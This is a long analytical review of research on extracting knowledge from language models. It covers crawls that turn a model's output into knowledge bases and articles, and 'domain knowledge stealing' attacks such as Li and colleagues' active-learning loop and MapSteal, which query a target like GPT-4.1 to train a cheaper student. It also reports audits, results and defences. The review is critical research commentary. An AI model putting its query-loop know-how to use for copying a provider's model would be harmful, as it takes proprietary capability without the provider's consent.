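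An empty queue is weak evidence that the crawl has found everything, because another run may follow different links. Giordano and Razniewski handled this instability by publishing only the triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. An operator who cared more about coverage would keep the triples from all ten runs and accept more errors.

Some crawls didn't finish. With GPT-4.1-mini, the Italian, German and French versions were still running after 96 hours, mostly because the model kept producing longer names for things it had already named. For example, "Government of Elam" led to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Of five other models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B finished in about an hour, with 960 and 737 entities respectively. Llama 4 Scout had reached 440,000 entities when the researchers stopped it, and DeepSeek-R1 had reached 190,000. The fifth, Teuken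 7B, kept returning answers in the wrong format.

Later tests suggest that these failures aren't specific to one language or model. Giordano and colleagues repeated the Babylon crawl with Llama 3.3 70B while evaluating GPTKB Studio, and the German and Italian versions finished in under 40 minutes with the original name-based method. But gpt-oss-120b, which had finished in an hour in the earlier study, was still running when it reached a six-hour limit, with over 7,000 entities. The combination of model, language and settings seems to matter. An operator can't predict the outcome but can watch the queue, which rises and then drains in a healthy crawl and keeps growing in a failing one.

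Crawls of larger topics can also finish. A crawl of Germany that started from Berlin and used the open model Gemma 4 26B ended after 6.3 days with 29,423 entities and 223,237 triples.

### Drift, invented entities and the depth limit

The early GPTKB attempts drifted into translations and facts about words. An object can be any phrase, and once a phrase becomes a subject, the model describes it and produces more phrases. The team's main remedy was to sort entities from literals in the second step. This doesn't always work, even with a topic restriction. Llama 4 Scout's crawl of ancient Babylon included the Central Bank of Iraq, which dates from 1947.

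Models also invent entities, often by continuing a series. GPT-4o-mini produced "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and then "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", and Llama 4 Scout made up identification numbers in the style of Wikidata. Teuken 7B repeated the last syllable of what looked like a Babylonian king's name, adding one "-mu" at a time, and the crawl counted each version as a new entity. The crawl has no outside source to check names against. It relies on the model to return an empty answer for a subject it has no information about, but a model that has just invented a subject may also invent facts about it.

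A depth limit stops all this, but it also cuts off real knowledge. Since the Babylon crawls took about twenty layers, Giordano and Razniewski suggest a rule for general crawls: if the limit is layer n, any topic reached by layer n − 20 should be complete. For the first GPTKB, n was 10, so the rule doesn't guarantee that any topic was complete. The narrower DAX 40 crawl needed only eight layers, so a topic of that size could have finished if the GPTKB crawl had reached it within the first two.

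Removing the limit might not help, because a general crawl passes through every topic and would never end if even one topic kept generating new names. An operator therefore has a reason to crawl a domain separately, with its own seed and its own limits on time and cost.

### Names with two meanings

Crawls before GPTKB 2.0 mostly identified an entity by its name. They therefore split one thing with several names into several entities, each with its own request, and merged different things with the same name into one entity with mixed-up facts. Ghosh and colleagues found more than 4,000 family triples in GPTKB v1.5 that link fictional characters to real people. For example, the character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* is listed as married to the historical Eliza Hamilton.

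GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity an identification number, a short description and a list of alternative names. Suppose the database already contains Munich, described as the capital of Bavaria, and the model generates a triple listing "Munich" as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. The software retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar names. It then gives a model the new triple and the five descriptions, and prompts it to classify "Munich" as one of these entities, a new entity or impossible to decide. A city can't be an actor's notable work, so the model should classify "Munich" as new and write a description of the 2005 film. When the film reaches the front of the queue, the software includes this description in the request so that the output concerns the film.

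The same comparison links different names for the same entity. In an example on the *GPTKB 2.0* project website (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a triple that contrasts the Emerald City with "The Big Apple" gives the model enough context to match the nickname to New York City.

Five candidates are too few for a name like "Faculty of Law", which 309 different entities in the database share. The software therefore runs a second check on any entity that seems new, comparing its description with those of entities that have exactly the same name. When Hu and colleagues left this check out of a smaller crawl, 22% of the sampled entities had a duplicate in the database, compared with about 5% for the full method.

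The method reduced 2,316,275 names to 1,592,185 entities and separated 131,990 entities that shared a name with at least one other. Identifying entities by name alone would have given the Eurozone 365 members. GPTKB 2.0 gives it 30, still more than the actual 21, because it sometimes treats a country and its government as two entities. The most common remaining error is merging entities that are related but distinct, which happened in 9 of 100 sampled cases where the names differed.

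Matching names takes time. If the software checked "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same time, before either was in the database, it would add both. So it finishes with one name before checking similar ones, which is one reason the crawl took 70 days and 47.7 million requests. In GPTKB Studio, matching raises the number of requests per triple about eightfold.

However, few of these extra requests have to go to the target model. Studio lets the user run the sorting and matching on a local model, so the target model answers only about one request per entity. Its provider therefore sees far fewer requests than the total.

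### Articles and epistemic twins

Triples leave out explanations and anything else that needs a paragraph. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles instead. For each subject, the model proposes section headings, then writes the article under them, marking links as Wikipedia does. These links supply the next subjects to write about.

Articles contain far more links than a crawl can use. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), which presents the website, reports that GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles with 70 million links. The software merged spelling variants, had the model reject generic terms such as "engineer", and checked the remaining names for duplicates, which left 1.06 million subjects for the queue. It still confuses two places that the articles both call "Dresden", because it merges them before the final check can separate them. Generation cost about $3,500,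 or roughly a third of a cent per article if all of it was spent on GPT-5-mini. Smaller runs on two other models bring the collection to about 1.3 million articles, most of them unaudited.

Saeed and Razniewski also compared the first 120,000 subjects from each of the three models. Although all three crawls started from Vannevar Bush, only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all of them, which they attribute to real differences in what the models know. That conclusion is probably too strong, because all three samples stop long before the crawl would have ended, and two models with identical knowledge could still differ in which subjects they reached first. Even when the same model ran the Babylon crawl twice with the same settings, the exact overlap was only a third.

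The ideal result of such a crawl would be a full epistemic twin, a large, readable approximation of everything a model would state as fact. *Epistemic Twins* contrasts this with the two usual ways of studying a model, testing it on chosen tasks and tracing its outputs back to particular weights. Both require the researcher to know what to look for, whereas anyone can search a twin for patterns that nobody predicted. Giordano and colleagues propose that twins should eventually accompany models as a standard aid to auditing, much as model cards, short documents on a model's intended uses and limits, do now.

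No existing database is a complete copy of a model's knowledge. GPTKB 2.0 warns that it probably lacks many obscure entities and facts, and it won't change when OpenAI updates its models. A provider that published a complete database would be giving away the facts that an operator would otherwise have to collect by questioning the model.

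## Choosing each question by what the student gets wrong

An operator using a crawl or a domain map treats every empty slot alike. An operator who is training a student model can ask fewer questions by skipping those the student already answers correctly, but must first find out which ones they are.

In their paper on domain knowledge stealing, Li and colleagues choose what to ask the target next based on the student's weaknesses. Machine learning researchers call this general approach active learning. The attack builds its list of concepts from the target's answers, as a crawl does.

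### How the loop works

The software first sends the target a few open-ended prompts that contain no specialist terms and extracts the concepts named in the replies. It then asks for domain-specific concepts only, and keeps those that come up again. This might be enough to identify the subject of a specialised medical model. GPT-4.1, the target in the experiments, is a general model, so the software still has to be directed towards medicine, and the published algorithm takes seed entities from a chosen domain as an input. The operator needs no medical expertise but presumably has to name the field.

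For each concept, the software writes four questions, about its definition, its types, its function and the larger whole it belongs to. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, the last two are about its physiological role or consequence and the broader condition it is part of. A hundred concepts give a pool of 400 questions. Li and colleagues defend these four kinds of question as "semantically complete", citing work on ontologies and theories of education. For medicine this is doubtful, because none of the four is about diagnosis or treatment. In their anaphylaxis example, emergency treatment comes up only in a follow-up.

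The main loop then repeats these steps:

1. The student answers the questions in the pool, and the software picks the one whose answer has the highest perplexity, a measure of uncertainty.
2. The target answers the same question, and the software adds the question and the target's answer to the training set.
3. If the two answers differ too much in meaning, the software asks the target to explain the student's mistake, such as calling anaphylaxis a chronic condition. The explanation joins the training set and can supply new concepts.
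4. If the target's answer covers several topics, the software splits it up and adds a follow-up question about each part to the pool.
5. Every so many rounds, the software groups recent answers by topic and moves a question from the smallest group to the front of the queue.
6. The student trains on what the software has collected so far.

Steps 3 to 5 use a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software treats an answer as too broad if any two neighbouring sentences have a similarity score below a threshold. These scores depend more on topic than on truth. Two sentences that differ only in calling anaphylaxis "acute" or "chronic" would probably score as similar, so step 3 can miss a direct contradiction.

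Step 5 is the loop's main check on coverage, but it works only for topics that have already come up. If no answer has mentioned tropical diseases, the software has no small group of answers about them to find.

### Perplexity as a guide

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. If the student answers question q with the tokens w₁, …, wₙ, the perplexity of the answer is

exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | q, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ).

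Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three tokens of an answer. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the student was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the perplexity would be about 1.16.

The operator can calculate this measure without contacting the target, because the student runs on the operator's own machine. The printed algorithm applies it to the question, but the accompanying text applies it to the student's answer, which makes more sense as a sign of what the student doesn't know.

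Li and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity measures missing knowledge only indirectly. A student that has firmly learned something false will state it with low perplexity, so the question ranks low in the pool and the error goes uncorrected. High perplexity can also mean that an answer has many good wordings, or that the topic is obscure. *Let Them Steal*, a later paper from the same laboratory, found that hints about obsolete medical ideas could lead the loop to use about three quarters of its questions on them. *KA2L* (2026), which concerns ordinary training, tries to separate known from unknown material using methods designed to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

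### The experiment and its two rivals

Li and colleagues trained two student models, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B, on 500 question-answer pairs each. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

The target may have received more than 500 requests, because the printed algorithm counts rounds. A round that triggers a correction includes a second request, and the search for initial concepts happens before the count starts.

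The medical tests were MedQA, which has multiple-choice questions from professional exams; PubMedQA, which has yes-no-maybe questions about research abstracts; and ChemProt, which covers how a chemical and a protein are related. The financial tests were FOMC, on statements about US monetary policy; HeadLine, on financial headlines; and FPB, on whether phrases from financial reports are positive, negative or neutral.

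For comparison, Li and colleagues rebuilt two earlier methods with the same students and the same budget of 500. Their versions differ a good deal from the originals.

In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) used one fixed template to ask ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo questions from a large public reading-comprehension set. They got 83,335 usable answers in 48 hours for $50. Their best student gave the exact answer 75% of the time, compared with 74% for ChatGPT. Every question came with a passage containing the answer, so the student learned to find answers in a text and didn't need to learn the facts. In the rebuilt version, the target answered 500 questions from public medical or financial question sets, and the choice of questions didn't depend on the student.

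Liu, Kang and colleagues (2024) introduced EvoKD in *Evolving Knowledge Distillation with Large Language Models and Active Learning*, using GPT-3.5 to teach a much smaller model to classify texts. GPT-3.5 looked at examples that the student had got right and wrong, described the student's weakness, and wrote new examples to address it, half of them hard and half easy. Without the easy examples, the average score on two datasets fell from 0.85 to 0.62, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the student forgetting what it had known. The loop above always picks the most uncertain question and does not deliberately include easy ones. A larger student trained with LoRA may be less prone to forgetting, but training only on what a student finds hard still seems risky.

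The rebuilt EvoKD kept the step-by-step selection but replaced the freshly written examples with the same fixed questions that Model Leeching used. This removed EvoKD's distinctive feature, so outperforming the rebuilt version is little evidence of outperforming the original.

### Results

The table gives the accuracy of the Llama student, in per cent:

| Test | Untrained | Model Leeching (rebuilt) | EvoKD (rebuilt) | Full attack | Target |
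|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 49.0 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 75.5 |
| PubMedQA | 55.3 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| ChemProt | 24.7 | 44.7 | 40.3 | 43.1 | 64.9 |
| FOMC | 41.0 | 48.5 | 43.5 | 54.0 | 67.1 |
| HeadLine | 78.7 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 83.9 | 88.3 |
| FPB | 65.9 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 73.0 |

On MedQA, the attack closed 13.0 of the 26.5 points between the student and the target, or about half the gap. On PubMedQA, it closed 19.6 of 24.8 points, or about four fifths.

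Much of this improvement did not depend on choosing questions by what the student got wrong. Model Leeching's fixed list produced 9.1 of the 13.0 points on MedQA and 19.0 of the 19.6 on PubMedQA. On ChemProt it beat the full attack by 1.6 points. The full attack had its clearest advantage on FOMC, where it beat Model Leeching by 5.5 points. With Gemma as the student, the full attack beat both rival methods on all six tests and raised the MedQA score from 57.1% to 64.6%.

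The two rebuilt methods also suggest how much these scores vary for other reasons. Li and colleagues state that both received the same prompts and differed only in how they ordered them. If each used all 500, the two students saw much the same material. Yet EvoKD scored 2.4 points higher than the other method on MedQA and 5.0 points lower on FOMC.

The paper slightly overstates the attack's efficiency. With 30% of the questions, the attack reached 59.5% on MedQA, which the text describes as better than both rivals at their full budgets. That score beats Model Leeching's 58.1% but not EvoKD's 60.5%. According to the text, both rivals also level off below 73% on PubMedQA, but the results table lists Model Leeching at 74.3%. The early progress is still notable, since 150 questions produced 10.5 of the eventual 13.0 points gained on MedQA.

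### Which parts of the loop mattered

Li and colleagues removed one component at a time and repeated two of the tests with the Llama student:

| Version | MedQA | Loss | FOMC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 62.0 | | 54.0 | |
| Without the return to the least-covered group | 60.8 | 1.2 | 53.4 | 0.6 |
| Without follow-ups to broad answers | 59.1 | 2.9 | 52.2 | 1.8 |
| Without feedback | 58.9 | 3.1 | 53.9 | 0.1 |

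The text says that removing follow-ups lowers the score most. That is true on FOMC, but on MedQA removing feedback lowered it by 0.2 points more. The text also describes removing feedback as harmful "particularly on FOMC", where it lowered the score by 0.1 points. The full attack's scores on both tests have a reported spread of 1.0 point between runs, so neither of these differences means much.

The "feedback" row is also ambiguous. The method section uses "feedback" to mean the requests for corrections, but the discussion of this table describes uncertainty-based scheduling, which would be the perplexity ranking. No row clearly isolates the perplexity ranking, although the paper presents it as the main source of the attack's efficiency.

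Follow-ups probably help on MedQA because they supply details that the four basic question types leave out, such as symptoms and treatment. The coverage step contributed less than follow-ups on both tests. Breadth may matter less than detail for a student's exam score, because the student can still use its original training when the collected answers don't cover a topic. A searchable store has no original training to draw on, so this table doesn't show that gaps in a store are harmless.

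### How much of the gain is knowledge?

Five hundred answers can't cover all of medicine. When Li and colleagues later reran the attack for their MapSteal paper, the target's output for the 500 medical pairs came to about 54,000 tokens, or roughly 40,000 words, the length of a short book. MedQA's test set has 1,273 questions, so a gain of 13 points is about 165 more correct answers. If each collected answer taught the student one fact, about a third of those facts would each have had to correct an answer the student would otherwise have got wrong. That is hard to believe, because the questions were generated without reference to the test.

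Much of the improvement could instead come from the format of the answers. If a test requires "yes", "no" or "maybe" and the model writes a paragraph, the marking software may count a correct answer as wrong. Training on a few hundred short answers can fix this without adding any medical knowledge.

In the financial results, for example, training on Model Leeching's questions about subjects such as economics and accounting raised Gemma from 41.9% to 60.1% on FPB, the test of whether a phrase is positive, negative or neutral. Accounting facts are little help with that task, so it is more plausible that Gemma could already judge the phrases and learned to answer in a form that the test accepted.

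Other researchers have also got much higher scores from the same Llama model without any extra training. *MedReason* (2025) and *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) both tested the untrained model:

| Llama-3.1 8B | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, Li and colleagues | 49.0 | 55.3 |
| Untrained, *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* | 51.8 (five options) | 77.6 |
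| Untrained, *MedReason* | 58.7 | 75.2 |
| After the attack, Li and colleagues | 62.0 | 74.9 |

On PubMedQA, the student scored slightly lower after the attack than the same model scored without training in both of the other papers. The setups differ, so score differences between papers are unreliable. But the untrained model's score varies by about 20 points between setups, which is as large as the whole reported gain, so the gain is very weak evidence of copied knowledge.

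The MedQA result holds up better, though the claim that the attack closed "half the gap" depends on low scores for both the student and the target. *Second Opinion Matters* (2025) measured GPT-4.1 at 86.8% on MedQA, compared with 75.5% in the attack paper. If the student really started at 58.7% and the target scored 86.8%, the attack closed 3.3 of 28.1 points, or about an eighth of the gap.

A more direct test would be to ask the student open questions about medicine before and after the attack and count the new correct statements. Yang and colleagues already compare models by counting distinct valid statements. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation covers only a few classification-style tasks.

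### Later tests of the attack

*Let Them Steal* reran the attack as a baseline to test a defence, also with GPT-4.1 as the target and Llama-3.1 8B as the student. After 500 questions, the student scored 58.3% on MedQA, compared with 78.0% for the target. The student's score was 3.7 points below the original result and about the same as the untrained model's score in *MedReason*.

The same experiments are also some of the best evidence that the choice of questions matters. The student agreed with the target on 62.3% of MedQA questions after the full attack, on 55.1% when the software picked the most uncertain questions from a fixed pool, and on 47.2% when it picked questions at random. Doubling the number of questions in the full attack to 1,000 raised agreement to 68.5%. If the student were learning only how to format its answers, agreement should have stopped rising sooner. But agreement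 includes shared mistakes, so it can rise without the student becoming more accurate.

When the defence diverted most of the questions to obsolete medical trivia, the student's accuracy on MedQA fell from 58.3% to 50.1%. Both students had trained on medical questions and answers, so the difference suggests that content matters as well as form. However, a different model, Gemini, had generated the trivia, and its answers may also have differed in style from GPT-4.1's, which could explain part of the drop.

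The MapSteal paper challenges the reasoning behind choosing questions by the student's mistakes. Before designing MapSteal, Li and colleagues reworded 179 medical questions that a small student, Qwen3.5-4B, had got wrong. The student then answered 129 of them (72%) correctly. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, and a full test would also reword questions the student had got right, to see how many it then missed. Still, if most mistakes disappear when the wording changes, they are a poor guide to what the student doesn't know.

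MapSteal therefore ignores the student until all the answers are in. Each question that the target proposes changes one part of an earlier one, for example by moving from multiple sclerosis in general to multiple sclerosis in pregnancy, and the software divides the budget evenly among the starting questions. Li and colleagues compared it with their earlier attack on three newer students, using 500 pairs in each case. These are the MedQA scores:

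| Student | Untrained | Earlier attack | MapSteal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 36.1 | 44.6 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 62.1 | 65.5 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.4 | 71.2 | 71.1 |

The earlier attack gained only 3.4 and 3.8 points with the two larger students, far less than the 13.0 points reported for Llama. With the smallest student, it gained 8.5 points on MedQA but lost 2.5 on MedMCQA, another medical exam. MapSteal did about as well or slightly better without using the student to choose questions, so the perplexity ranking doesn't seem necessary for gains of this size. The earlier attack was cheaper, with fees to the target's provider of about $1.31 per medical run, against $5.10 for MapSteal, whose requests are much longer.

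Even MapSteal's additional questions didn't always help. In computer science, training on the answers to 46 starting questions raised the 4B student's score by 5.6 points, but expanding the set to 500 pairs lowered it by 0.6. In law, the expansion lowered the score by 2.4 points. Similarly, in medicine, the first 40 pairs produced more than half of MapSteal's gain.

Newer models have also made these tests less informative. Without the attack's training, Qwen3.5-4B scores 62.1% on MedQA, the same score the attack achieved with a Llama student about twice its size. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that twelve current models scored between 67.5% and 94.7% on MedQA. Their PubMedQA scores ranged only from 74.8% to 81.6%, so that test barely separates them. Both tests cover published medicine, much of which freely available models already know, so a gain on either can't show that the student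 acquired knowledge that only the target had.

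## What the collected answers are worth

An operator who has filled all 10,000 slots of the cheese map can put the answers in a searchable store or train a student model on them. The store keeps every answer exactly as the target gave it, while the student may fail to learn an answer or may forget something else in learning it. Either way, the value of the collection depends first on how many of the answers are true.

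### The audit of GPTKB v1.5

The most detailed evidence comes from the audit of GPTKB v1.5, the database of 100 million triples from GPT-4.1. Ghosh and colleagues sampled 100 triples from each layer of the crawl and ran a web search on each triple's subject and object. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, read the top five search snippets and labelled each triple true, plausible or false. It labelled 75% true, 5.5% plausible and 19.5% false.

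The audit's figure of 75% is lower than GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, which suggests that such exams exaggerate a model's accuracy. The comparison is loose, because MMLU is multiple-choice, while a crawl makes the model produce every fact from scratch. An operator also needs the model to produce facts from scratch, so 75% is the more relevant figure.

Accuracy varied only modestly by domain:

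| Subject of the triple | Judged false | Judged plausible | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 27.3% | 0% | 72.7% |
| Sports | 24.1% | 8.4% | 67.5% |
| Science | 23.8% | 5.6% | 70.6% |
| Business | 23.0% | 8.1% | 68.9% |
| Organisations | 20.0% | 7.8% | 72.2% |
| People | 19.3% | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Places | 17.5% | 6.8% | 75.7% |

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that business and sports have the fewest true triples because their facts are more often numerical and change quickly. They also suggest that the errors in politics mirror polarised political debate. But the politics sample may have been tiny, since 8 and 3 triples out of 11 would give the reported 72.7% and 27.3%.

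Accuracy didn't fall with distance from the seed, even though the deeper layers contained fewer entities that Wikidata also lists, so an operator can't find the errors by distrusting answers about obscure subjects.

To see what the errors looked like, the team checked random triples by hand until they had 50 they could not verify. In 32 of these, the object was wrong but usually related to the right answer. For example, one triple lists William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he served a different Ohio district. Another nine had ambiguous, obscure or non-existent subjects. The last nine had dubious relations, which probably came from the software that merged similar relations rather than from the target model.

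The database is also inconsistent. If it records that A is married to B, it should also record that B is married to A, but only 16% of spouse triples have this counterpart. When the team asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing counterparts, it gave the right name in 9% of cases, no answer in 13% and a wrong answer in the rest. A single rule that adds the reverse of every recorded marriage can fix the inconsistency, but it would also add the reverse of any false ones.

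A general crawl like this one covers some domains far more than others. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 60% belonged to the humanities and 24% to the arts, while 0.2% belonged to science, and the share for health rounded to zero. An operator who wanted medical knowledge would get almost none from such a crawl. The entities are also skewed geographically, with 32% of the cities and 22% of the companies in the United States.

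The database records 1.16 women for every man, compared with about 0.2 in Wikidata. Ghosh and colleagues read this as a sign that OpenAI deliberately corrected for gender bias. But only 22% of the people have a recorded gender, so the ratio may mostly reflect when GPT-4.1's output includes gender. Less prominent occupations still follow stereotypes, with 39.5 female nurses for every male nurse. The audit found no consistent political slant. Positive facts, such as awards, were about equally common for US Democrats and Republicans.

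### What models leave out

An audit of a finished database can't show which facts are missing. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) measured both errors and omissions. They gave 20 models the names of 500 entities from Wikipedia and prompted each model for all its knowledge of them. For comparison, they extracted about 110 facts per entity from its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Precision is the share of a model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of the extracted facts that appear in the model's output.

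| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6% | 5.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall of all 20 models, but it still left out about two thirds of the facts. Low precision can come from unconfirmed statements as well as false ones. Across all the models, the sources contradicted 11.5% of the sampled statements and neither supported nor contradicted another 24.2%.

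A model can know more than its recall suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities at low reasoning effort but for only 15 at high effort, and its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski suspect is a side effect of safety training. The benchmark therefore measures what a model outputs in response to one broad request, and asking twenty specific questions about each entity might get more.

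Narrower questions do not always give better results. The LMCRAWL method, which asks about each relation separately, reduced GPT-5.4's precision from 70.9% to 51.7% and slightly reduced its recall. With Llama 4 Scout, the same method gave better results overall than the single broad request.

### High coverage and hidden errors

Coverage counts filled slots, so an operator can raise it by asking the target for more answers, but some of the extra answers will be wrong. When Giordano and Razniewski asked DeepSeek V3.2 for longer lists of facts, its precision fell from 68.6% to around 50%. They also asked models about 100 things that don't exist, such as a "Milan Flying Public Transport System". GPT-5.4 produced 213 triples about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 triples about 43 of them, and Llama 4 Scout produced triples about 91 of them.

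Suppose 80% of the answers in the cheese map are correct, which is close to the audit's figure. The 10,000 filled slots then hold 8,000 correct answers and 2,000 errors. Both look the same in the store, so the operator can't pick out the errors without another source.

The last slots may also add more errors than facts. If the first 8,000 answers are 90% correct and the 2,000 hardest are 40% correct, filling those last 2,000 slots raises coverage from 80% to 100% and the number of correct answers from 7,200 to 8,000, but it also raises the number of errors from 800 to 2,000.

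Errors also accumulate when a query combines several facts. If each answer has an 80% chance of being correct and errors are independent, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five answers behind a conclusion are correct.

Automatic checking costs little and is faster than checking by hand. The whole *Beyond Questions* study cost about $705, including $55 for web searches on roughly 11,000 entities. At that rate, searches for 500 cheeses would cost about $2.50. Building the reference collection took about two minutes per entity, so 500 cheeses would take about 17 hours. Judging 10,000 answers would take another five to eight hours, whereas a person spending one minute on each answer would need 167 hours.

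The automatic judge confirmed 91.5% of facts taken from Wikipedia and accepted only 2.2% of false ones. At those rates, the operator would keep 7,320 of the 8,000 correct cheese answers and only 44 of the 2,000 errors. This is a best case, because the researchers made the false facts by swapping in an object from another entity, and such errors are probably easier to spot than the near misses in GPTKB. The judge also confirmed only 56.2% of facts taken from web snippets, partly because the search for supporting passages missed some. It agreed with human checkers on 80% of a sample of 200 judgements.

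A more basic limit on checking is that the operator can't verify the most valuable answers, which are the ones only the target model can supply. If a web page confirms an answer, the operator could have taken the fact from that page instead.

### Teaching facts to a student

A student needs to learn the answers as well as receive them, and early attempts went badly. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained LLaMA models on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of facts about Wikipedia entities, the training made the students worse:

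| Training | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Posted conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The students had learned its confident tone but not its facts. Fine-tuning on the 6,000 targeted questions, which ChatGPT had written, closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger student and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning adds much knowledge and think it mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows. The result may therefore be less encouraging for an operator with a domain map than it looks.

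Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this more directly with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They counted a fact as unknown if the model failed to give it in 170 attempts, then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its mistakes on other questions increased roughly linearly as it learned the unknown facts.

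In the most extreme test, the model was trained only on facts it didn't know. When training stopped early, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions it had known best. After 50 passes through the data, when it had memorised all the new facts, it correctly answered 55.8% of them. Stopping early prevents most of this damage but doesn't solve the operator's problem, because the model has learned few of the new facts by then.

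More recent work suggests that the damage is avoidable. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Ordinary training taught it about 95% of the unknown facts but lowered its accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points. They then added a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the same model, so that training minimised

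L_task + λ L_distill.

Here L_task measures errors on the training answers, L_distill measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the earlier copy's, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With the penalty, the drop in performance on known facts shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that invented names caused forgetting when they resembled real ones, while random codes caused almost none, even with a million new facts. For example, after training on the claim that the made-up city Bergadena is in Greece, the model gave wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. New facts seem to interfere with similar old ones, so a student that learns about hundreds of obscure cheeses might start making mistakes about famous ones. The 95% score comes from the questions the model had trained on, so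 it doesn't show that the model could use the facts in other ways.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by removing from the training data any claim that the student couldn't recall before this training. In a test of 500 biographies, the share of statements that the evidence supported rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the student refused 252 of the requests and the number of supported statements fell by half. The method doesn't help a copier, because it discards the facts that the student lacks. Becker and colleagues recommend adding new knowledge through retrieval, where the model looks things up in a store, or through further pretraining, which continues the original training on new text.

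### Rewriting each fact many times

Further pretraining on a small collection fails if each fact appears only once or twice. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, addressed this by generating more text from 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. A model listed the entities in each document, then wrote about how pairs and triplets of them were related, which produced 455 million tokens. After training on this text, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could answer questions about the documents without access to them. Its accuracy improved by 80% as much as the original model's did when it was given the documents.

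Later methods improved on this. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a model devised its own ways of studying each document. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 66% on a set of factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, compared with an implied score of about 16% for ordinary fine-tuning.

*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got better results than either method with seven fixed prompts, which ask for text such as a case study, a discussion or a teacher's explanation. The prompts were used to generate 120 million tokens from 200 short Wikipedia passages, about 4,000 times the original text. After training on this text, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered 91.3% of questions about the passages without seeing them, up from 31.3%. Before this training, the model scored 91.4% when given the passages. Results on longer documents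 were weaker, rising from 39.3% to 57.0%.

These results revise the pessimistic conclusion of 2023 and 2024. A student can learn new facts from a small collection if it sees each one in enough different forms. In the test with Wikipedia passages, the Qwen model also did its own rewriting. An operator could likewise have the student rewrite the answers, so the target would need to supply each fact only once and its provider wouldn't see the rewriting. The main requirement is computing power. If the 10,000 cheese answers averaged 30 tokens, rewriting them at the same ratio would produce 1.2 billion tokens.

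But these experiments all started from source documents, while an operator starts from a target's answers. Rewriting those answers would repeat each of the 2,000 errors as often as each of the 8,000 correct answers. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that distillation doesn't correct a teacher's mistakes, and *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that it can also pass on overconfidence. The student also adds its own errors. If it learned 91% of the answers from a store that was 80% accurate, it would answer about 73% of the questions correctly.

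Errors are also harder to remove from a student than from a store, where the owner can correct a wrong answer by changing one row. A student's owner has to find out whether the student learned the error, train it again, and check that the correction hasn't damaged anything else. For looking up facts, a store is usually the better product. The two can also be combined. Yang and colleagues found that their trained student did better with retrieval than the untrained model did.

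### How much harm does copying do?

The provider's loss of revenue depends on what customers could get elsewhere. Wikidata has 1.62 billion statements, about sixteen times as many as GPTKB v1.5, and anyone can download it for free. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also contain much of the same material. One of them, Kimi K2.5, ranked fourth of the 20 models in *Beyond Questions* on a score that combines precision and recall, statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.4. Collected answers also go out of date. Dates in GPTKB v1.5 become scarce around June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends.

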